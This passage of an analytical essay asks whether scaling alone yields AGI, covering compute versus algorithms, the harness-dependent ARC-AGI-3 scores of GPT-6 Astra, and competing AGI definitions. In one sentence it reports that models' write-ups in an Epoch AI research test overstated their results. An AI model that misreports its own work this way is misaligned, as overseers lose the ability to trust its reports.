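Patel and Han's figures are far lower. If the gains from data and design multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. The two estimates differ in scope, since Patel and Han looked only at pretraining in small models. But the gap might also mean that better methods help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides good evidence for this. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient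 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They traced most of the rest to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer that language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so small experiments were a poor guide to its value in large ones.

If many algorithms behave in this way, there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from compute. A transformer would have been a minor improvement with little compute, and running an LSTM with a great deal of it would have been a poor use of money. Asking how much each contributed is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests this might also mean that research would slow down if compute stopped growing, because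 some new methods only prove better at sizes nobody has tried yet, though he counts METR's finding that it could foresee no bottlenecks as evidence against this.

OpenAI's published losses seem at first to offer a more direct measurement. In an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, whereas ordinary scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Using the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling laws and starting from a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 would take about 1.6 times the compute, and a fall of 0.156 would take about 45 times. The exponent comes from web text and the losses come from OpenAI's own code, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures. OpenAI is unlikely to have been expanding its training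 runs 45-fold a year, so something other than compute probably improved as well.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more mundane explanation for the sudden bend. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then used the compute that had been waiting. Compute and ideas would then both have contributed to the bend, in unknown proportions. gw does not insist that this is true but thinks any other explanation should have to beat it, which seems fair. The bend may also be partly an artefact, a worry Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits measuring the loss on a small amount of text.

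Kaplan, who can see figures that outsiders cannot, is the most definite. He reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes him as saying that loss is "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". That would be hard to explain if compute alone determined what models could do.

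This counts strongly against the view that recent progress came mainly from larger training runs. It is weaker evidence against the scaling claim, because a supporter can reply that better algorithms only reduced the compute needed for AGI, and that the old ones would have got there eventually with enough compute. The efficiency figures cannot be used to rebut this reply, because they are calculated on the assumption that it is true. If a new algorithm is equivalent to six times the compute, the old algorithm would have done as well with six times as much. If the old algorithm could never have reached some ability, no such number exists for that ability. Compute also helps indirectly, since researchers need it to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

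### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran Astra with two harnesses, as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions to save space. The foundation repeated the test at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before each move.

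| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the best in each column. At the same effort setting, the columns differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The parameters were the same throughout, so the harness must account for these gaps.

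The table is also a small frozen-recipe experiment, because within each column only the reasoning effort varies. With the standard harness, the score rose steeply from low effort to maximum. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference, since the model was close to a perfect score even with none. How much a developer gains by scaling one ingredient can therefore depend on a piece of software that nobody scaled. (Effort is an imperfect stand-in for compute here. The maximum setting was the cheapest of the standard runs, at about $26,000, perhaps because a model that thinks harder wastes fewer moves. The adapter run that scored 99.9 percent cost less still, about $19,000.)

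TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system achieved the 99.9 percent, while OpenAI sells a model. The article also concedes that any developer can use the features in question. OpenAI describes the adapter as a change of two settings that better matches real use and does not target this benchmark. OpenAI has a point, since a person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would probably play badly too, and nobody would conclude that the person was stupid. ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as tests of different things, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard one.

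Both sides are partly right, because the scaling claim covers both what a system will be able to do and why. It makes sense to judge ability by the whole system, since an employer does not care whether a memory is stored in the parameters or in the software around them. But the claim also says that scaling alone produces the ability, and to test that, the harness has to be counted separately. If a model passes only with a memory that engineers designed for it, the system has met the target, but the result does not show that scaling alone is enough.

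Even Astra's lower score doesn't clearly show how much scaling contributed. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent with the standard harness. Many reports, including one by TNW, compare this with Astra's 99.9 percent, although the fair comparison is with 62.7 percent. The remaining difference of 55 points is due to the model, but OpenAI credits Astra to "years of research and big bets" across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the difference comes from size. It would also help to know how Sol would score with the adapter. It might do much better, since TNW reports that a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia took another company's model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 percent to clearing every level.

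A fixed version of the scaling claim therefore has to specify the harness, or at least the kind of harness allowed. A sensible rule would allow general-purpose software that existed before anyone saw the test and exclude anything written for the test. The frozen-recipe experiment would use the same harness for every model in the series.

### If the model invents the missing method

In the hardest case for any definition of "alone", a developer freezes a recipe and trains a very large model, which falls short of the target because it cannot keep learning after its training ends. The model then designs a new training method that fixes this problem. The developer uses the method to train a second model, which meets the target.

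If a scaled-up model fell short of AGI but produced the new idea that led to it, a supporter could say that people contributed only compute and that the idea was itself a product of scale. A critic could say that the first model failed and that AGI did need a new idea, whoever had it. Both would have their facts right. Marcus's wording of the claim, AGI from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation", favours the critic, since an innovation by a machine is still an innovation. The supporter would be right if the claim were only that AGI needs no further human ideas.

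The version about human ideas is a legitimate claim, but it needs its own conditions. The compute limit has to cover the whole process, including the first model's experiments and the second model's training. The process also has to run without human help. If researchers chose the problem, discarded the model's bad proposals and recognised the good one, human judgement supplied part of the answer. The cleanest test would give the model a budget and a goal, leave it to work alone, and examine what it produced.

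Epoch AI ran a modest test of this type in October 2026, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group asked models to discover a training method as good as one from a recent research paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated the results.

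Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence about invention, and any test of this design will age quickly for the same reason. The test also used only one method, which was fairly ordinary by the standards of the debate. Matching it would have shown that a model could do good research, but not that it could find the fundamental idea that critics believe is missing. Failure at the easier task is therefore more informative than success would have been, at least about the models of that autumn.

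A broader test had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and they did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Agents do much better where success is easy to check. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that produced low-level code that ran more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the task called the strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". The same post contrasts this kind of work with Muon, a new way of updating a network's parameters, which human researchers developed and which cut a small test model's training time by 21 percent.

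Current evidence thus suggests that models can improve a recipe but cannot yet supply its deeper ideas, though the tests are few and the models are changing fast. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Such contributions would not be enough to show that AGI needs no further human ideas. Supporters of that claim would need records of who chose the problems, designed the experiments and decided which results to keep.

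## How the target moves, and when a change is legitimate

Even people who agree on what counts as scaling can disagree about whether it has worked, because they keep changing what a machine must do to count as generally intelligent. Some make the standard stricter after a machine has met it, while others loosen it so that they can announce success. Test makers also replace tests that no longer measure what they were meant to measure, much as a school replaces an exam after the questions leak. These changes can be hard to tell apart, and each side tends to accuse the other of moving the goalposts.

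### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as intelligent once machines can do it. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had put it more briefly around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Taken literally, his line would make AGI impossible and the scaling claim false whatever anyone built, because anything a machine managed to do would no longer count as intelligence.

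Chess is the standard example, and the clearest case comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who made Tesler's remark famous. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might well get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Deep Blue won a full match the following year.

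Hofstadter had changed his test for general intelligence, but he had a good reason. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second but could not play checkers or discuss poetry. Its success at chess therefore showed that playing chess well does not require general intelligence, and Hofstadter openly admitted that he had been wrong to think it did.

The AI effect is often a correction of this sort. It becomes a fault when critics forget that they made the prediction, or make the same kind of prediction about the next task just as confidently. Someone who has been wrong about chess, Go and conversation has learned about both those tasks and how well they can guess which tasks need general intelligence.

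### Lowering the bar

Pressure in the other direction comes largely from AI companies. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In December 2024, just after the company released its reasoning model o1, Vahid Kazemi, a member of its technical staff, wrote on X that in his opinion OpenAI had already achieved AGI. He conceded that its models did not outperform every human at every task, but thought they were "better than most humans at most tasks".

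This is a much lower bar because it leaves out autonomy and compares the machine with people who have mostly never learned the task. A program can translate Finnish better than most people without being good enough to replace a translator. Kazemi was speaking for himself, but his post shows how a small change of wording can let someone claim that a forecast has already come true.

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading laboratories now try to remove it. But it can be hard to tell whether someone has lowered the standard for AGI or returned to an older meaning of the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could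 do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks many people who now deny that AGI exists have confused it with superintelligence.

So Agüera y Arcas can accuse his opponents of raising the bar, and they can reply that he has lowered it. The term never had one agreed definition, so there is no official starting point to measure either change against. We can still check whether a particular person or organisation has departed from something they said earlier.

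### A machine passes the Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine passed. He treated passing as sufficient for practical purposes, but not as necessary.

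Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test with modern systems for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Nearly 300 people took part, some of them students and the rest recruited from an online panel. In each round, a judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with another participant and one with a program, then decided which was the person. If nobody could distinguish a program from a person, judges would pick the program as the person about half the time.

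Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73 percent of its rounds. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent and LLaMa 38 percent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won 21 percent, slightly less than the 23 percent won by ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions.

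Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was generally intelligent, and Jones and Bergen did not. They regarded the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems, and its result as one of many pieces of evidence about intelligence. Their results support this view. GPT-4.5 went from clearly losing to clearly winning when it was given a written persona, with no change to its parameters, and a program with no understanding fooled almost a quarter of the judges.

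Some sceptics had found faults in the Turing test before GPT-4.5 passed it, so they did not invent their objections to dismiss that result. In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed a version of the test. Within days, Gary Marcus wrote in The New Yorker that this mainly showed how easy people are to fool. He proposed a replacement test in which a program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. He wrote this eleven years before GPT-4.5 passed, though in response to another machine's supposed success.

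### What ARC-AGI tries to measure

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, tried to avoid the mistake people had made with chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives his definition of intelligence as a system's efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new problems are from the old ones. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

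A test of this has to stop the solver from preparing. Chollet's first attempt, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of puzzles, each with its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. It then gets two tries at applying the rule to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that the puzzles assume only what children usually know by the age of four, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

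Machines did badly on the puzzles for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper on the newest version, the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next four years but made little progress. The breakthrough came in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent (ARC Prize, 2025). GPT-4.5, a very large model without that kind of reasoning, scored 10.3 percent.

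This is some of the best evidence against the scaling claim in its 2020 sense, because an ability that barely improved with larger pretraining appeared when developers changed the method. Anyone who counts reasoning at answering time as another form of scaling will see the same results as a success for scaling.

### From the first version to the second

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3's result. The new test kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder to find. Rules could interact or depend on context, or the solver might have to work out what a symbol stood for. People needed about five minutes for a typical puzzle, up from 30 seconds. Language models without reasoning scored zero, and ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview would get about 4 percent.

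The old test had faults that did not depend on o3, though the timing alone makes it look as if the foundation made the test harder because a machine had passed it. Brute-force search could solve many of the old puzzles, and the foundation now dropped every one that a contestant had solved in 2020. It had already listed these weaknesses and promised a new version in its technical report on the 2024 contest, published about two weeks before OpenAI announced o3's score.

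Scores rose faster on the second version than on the first. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, got 24 percent. That December, ARC Prize (2025) verified 54 percent for a harness that the start-up Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq reached 75 percent on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 a few weeks later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, and that three other teams beat the grand prize threshold of 85 percent.

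These contest results do not show that size was the deciding factor. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. It used an open-source model compressed to run on four graphics processors without internet access. One set of agents wrote and tested candidate solutions, and another program revised them. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices working together.

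By then ARC Prize had evidence that the puzzles no longer measured what Chollet wanted them to measure. The foundation's software gives models each grid as an array of numbers, with no key showing which colour each number stands for. Yet while solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours in ARC's files. It had presumably learned them from ARC material in its training data. A developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions and training on them. A new puzzle would then resemble something the model had already practised. ARC Prize could not tell whether any developer had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

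ARC Prize's benchmark is an example of a proxy becoming less reliable. The scores still measured an ability, and ARC Prize thought the models had made real progress, but nobody could tell any longer how much of a high score came from handling something new.

### From below 1 percent to Astra

The foundation had already started on a replacement, because puzzles printed on a page cannot test whether a solver knows how to explore. It previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025 and released the full version on 25 March 2026. Its 135 games come without instructions and run on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has only a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Most of the games are private, and the designers made them different from the public ones so that practising on the public set would be of limited use.

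The scoring follows Chollet's definition by rewarding players who need little experience. If a capable human tester finished a level in h moves and the model took a moves, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for levels where it beats the human. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, which limits the benefit of a lucky start. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

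ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100 percent for humans and 0.26 percent for frontier AI, with the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5 percent. Two newer models did no better that spring: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings to find out why. The models often identified what a key did but not how it could help them win. They also treated new games as if they were Tetris or Frogger. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then relied on that theory more heavily and never recovered on the second level.

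GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8 percent in the summer. On 3 September, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own memory features. Less than six months earlier, the best models had scored half a percent.

With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but it reported that the best models had not borne this out. A developer could in principle have trained a model on thousands of similar games it had made itself, a risk ARC Prize had pointed out at launch. Even so, Astra did very well on a test that ARC Prize had designed around abilities it thought machines lacked.

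### What a solved test would mean

In December 2024, Chollet said AGI would be here when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize adopted this as its definition when it launched ARC-AGI-2. Each version of the test therefore samples a larger gap between people and machines, and a perfect score on one version shows only that this version no longer contains such tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 paper called the gap "definitionally a moving target". According to TBPN Digest (2026), ARC Prize had already begun work on a fourth version in March 2026 and had plans for a fifth. When it called Astra a major milestone but not AGI in September, it was applying a rule it had published well before.

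One weakness of the rule is that a failed search can never prove that no such tasks exist. As with Popper's "there are no white ravens", a single example would refute the claim, but the failure to find one depends heavily on who searches and how hard. ARC Prize states on its website that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence", so the organisation looking for the gap has also taken a side on whether scaling can close it. It has reported unwelcome results promptly, but a fixed version of the scaling claim would be better tested by an independent group with a set budget and time limit. If the group found no such tasks after a year of searching, the target would count as met.

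### Four checks on a change of target

When people change the target, it matters first whether they had offered the old test as sufficient for general intelligence or only as a sign of it. Hofstadter had treated world-class chess as sufficient, so he had a failed prediction to admit. ARC Prize had not said that about any one version of its test. It also matters whether people announced the change before the result, since a later change may be a reaction to it. They should have a reason besides the result, as ARC Prize did when Gemini 3 used the test's colour code without being given it. A machine's success does not by itself show that the old test was too easy. Ordinary humans should also be able to pass the new test, since otherwise it requires more than human intelligence.

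A change that fails some of these checks may still be an improvement. Hofstadter, for example, was right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. But the old result still has to be recorded as a success or failure of whatever people predicted from it.

Kazemi's version of AGI does poorly. OpenAI had offered its charter definition as a full account of AGI, he relaxed it after a new model came out, and his post gave no separate reason for preferring the easier wording. His version passes the check about ordinary humans, but so does almost any lowered standard. A more useful check for lowered standards is whether something obviously short of general intelligence would also meet them. Agüera y Arcas does better, because his argument for separating generality from level of ability does not depend on any one model's score.

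Among the sceptics, Marcus does fairly well on the Turing test. He rejected it long before GPT-4.5 passed, explained what was wrong with it, and proposed a replacement that most people could pass, which was to follow a television programme. His timing was less good in relation to the chatbot Eugene Goostman, because he proposed the replacement after Goostman was said to have passed. Sceptics do worse on these checks if they cited the scores below 1 percent in the spring of 2026 as proof that language models cannot adapt to new situations, then dismissed Astra's score as skill at video games. Having accepted the test as evidence against the models in March, they should have accepted it as evidence in their favour in September.

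The same goes for enthusiasts who blamed the low scores on the harness and then treated the high score as the arrival of AGI. OpenAI has a partial defence, because it argued for its preferred settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, five weeks before Astra's result. But it did so only after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly without them.

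ARC Prize has most trouble with the check about ordinary humans. Its claim that humans score 100 percent describes what a group achieved collectively. Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so most of the people who tried a given game may have failed it. The efficiency baseline also leaves out everyone who failed the level. On ARC-AGI-2, the average participant scored 60 percent, well below the 85 percent a machine needed for the grand prize. Poetiq's system had passed that human average by the end of 2025, while the official comparison still showed machines far behind.

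The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will make this harder. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require the solver to invent new ideas instead of applying known ones. The foundation committed to a fourth version before Astra's result, and it has a reasonable motive for testing invention, since every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a set goal, unlike most of life. Ordinary people may pass easily if the ideas only have to be new to them. But most people seldom invent anything that nobody has thought of before, so if the ideas must be new to the world, most people would fail and the test would no longer meet ARC Prize's own rule that its tasks be easy for humans.

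## One model judged by rival definitions

Definitions of AGI vary between people as well as over time, so people can examine the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies. The clearest case so far followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, when some people announced AGI and others denied it after looking at much the same test results.

### The announcements of September 2026

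Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman said at the launch briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had been vaguer before the launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

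"AGI has arrived," Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang did not define AGI in the post. In March, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, by which he meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang did not mention this benchmark in September. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had told investors in August that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

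Astra had achieved its most striking result on ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". TNW reports that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Gary Marcus complained within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that the models were astounding but "absolutely" not AGI.

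A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, examined both announcements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". But the charter is worded differently, and Brockman offered no such definition in the Stratechery interview. Even if he had it in mind, "generally smarter" would need a good deal of explanation before anyone could test it.

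In OpenAI's own launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its all-round performance should probably call Fable 5.1 AGI too.

### Five definitions and what they measure

OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The best evidence on whether Astra meets this definition comes from simulated office work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, up from 18.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. The gains are large, but the definition requires a comparison with people, and OpenAI compared Astra only with other models. A competent worker might score far more than 41 percent on AutomationBench,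 or less. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts or how much help a "highly autonomous" system may have.

Halperin suggests looking at interest rates instead. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should rise. His rule of thumb is that they rise about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10 percent would mean real rates near 10 percent, and Roytburg reports that they are far below that. This is reasonable evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. It is weaker evidence about the charter's definition, because companies might take years to adopt a system that could already do most of their work.

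"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates systems by breadth (narrow or general) and depth of performance. It grades autonomy separately. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The higher levels are "expert" (90th percentile), "virtuoso" (99th) and "superhuman". A competent AGI has to reach the skilled median on most cognitive tasks, and the researchers thought this level came closest to what people had usually meant by AGI. They placed the chatbots of 2023 at "emerging".

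Astra is surely well above the skilled median in mathematics, where it scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of a benchmark of research-level problems. But the DeepMind researchers described what a suitable set of tests would look like without supplying one, so nobody can say whether Astra reaches the median on most cognitive tasks.

The research firm Forrester also calls Astra "competent", in a different sense. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the firm published in August 2025, a year before the model existed. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, working with others and building its own tools. Yet its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could reach that stage without the breadth or autonomy that the definition requires.

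*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It measures this using ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to be AGI.

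GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points each for reading and writing and for mathematics, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing. It scored 4 each for working memory, vision and recalling what it knows without making things up, and 3 for speed. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories.

Adding up the scores lets strong abilities hide weak ones, since a model could reach 90 points while remembering nothing from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter way of combining the scores, so that strengths cannot make up for gaps. A geometric mean would be a simple example. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's single zero would bring its total to zero. The choice of method greatly affects how close a model appears to be to AGI, but not which models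 qualify, because 100 points requires full marks in everything either way.

The latest model scored here is GPT-5, and Astra's score would depend heavily on what the examiner counted as memory. With OpenAI's harness for programmers, Astra keeps notes and searches its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system's memory sits in its parameters or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system learns and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test each ability separately because a system can often complete a task by compensating for an ability it lacks. Astra might therefore get several points for its notes from an examiner who agreed with Brockman and none from one who agreed with Hendrycks.

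ARC Prize uses Chollet's measure, learning efficiency, to define AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The small number of moves Astra needed on the foundation's games is good evidence of efficient learning within a game. But counting moves leaves out all of Astra's training, which Chollet's definition takes into account. Forrester also notes that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, which makes it hard to say that Astra has acquired a skill, as ARC Prize's definition requires.

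The most generous standard comes from four academics at the University of California, San Diego. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) started from the flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought. They cited the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 had passed the year before. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist. If they are right, AGI arrived at least seven months before Astra.

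Critics of the comment object that it treats people and language models as similar black boxes and judges both by their outputs, even though our concept of intelligence comes from people, whereas engineers built the models to predict text. That is mainly an objection to using the word "intelligence". The standard is also hard to apply because flexibility and generality come in degrees, so anyone judging a particular model still has to choose a cut-off.

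| Definition | Unit of measurement | Evidence for Astra or a later model | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work done autonomously | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; newer models fell short in an October test of AI research | Undetermined | Comparison with workers across many jobs; a rule about physical work |
| DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Breadth, and depth as a human percentile | Very strong in mathematics and programming | At least "emerging"; "competent" undetermined | An agreed list of tasks and the scores of skilled adults |
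| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks) | Points out of 100 | GPT-5 scored 57; Astra can keep notes | Probably not met | Astra's score on all ten; a ruling on notes as memory |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Experience needed to acquire a skill | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Not met if physical skills count; otherwise undetermined | Open-ended tasks, lasting skills, an allowance for training |
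| General competence (*Nature* comment) | Flexible competence across many domains | Earlier models had already passed the Turing test | Met | A cut-off |

### Abilities that belong to different systems

The AGI Society compared Astra with a longer list of tests. The list included the "coffee test" attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, an employment test, and ten demanding tasks chosen by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The society found that Astra had not been tested directly on several of the listed abilities. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

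It also warned against crediting one system with what several have done. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. If the proof holds up, someone arguing that AI in general has reached human level can cite it, but someone arguing that Astra is AGI cannot credit Astra with it. The same applies to the driving of Waymo's robotaxis, whose safety record is also on the society's list.

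Sceptics should follow the same rule. Halperin supported his doubts by describing how a model moved his old playlists to Spotify, but only with three hours of his supervision. That model was GPT-5.6, not Astra. GPT-5's 57 points in the table above are a rough guide to where Astra started, and a much weaker guide to where it is now. The October result in the first row, from Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, also came from other models. It suggests that AI still couldn't do some valuable research work that autumn, but research is only a small part of the economy.

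### Who wrote the definition, and who gains from it

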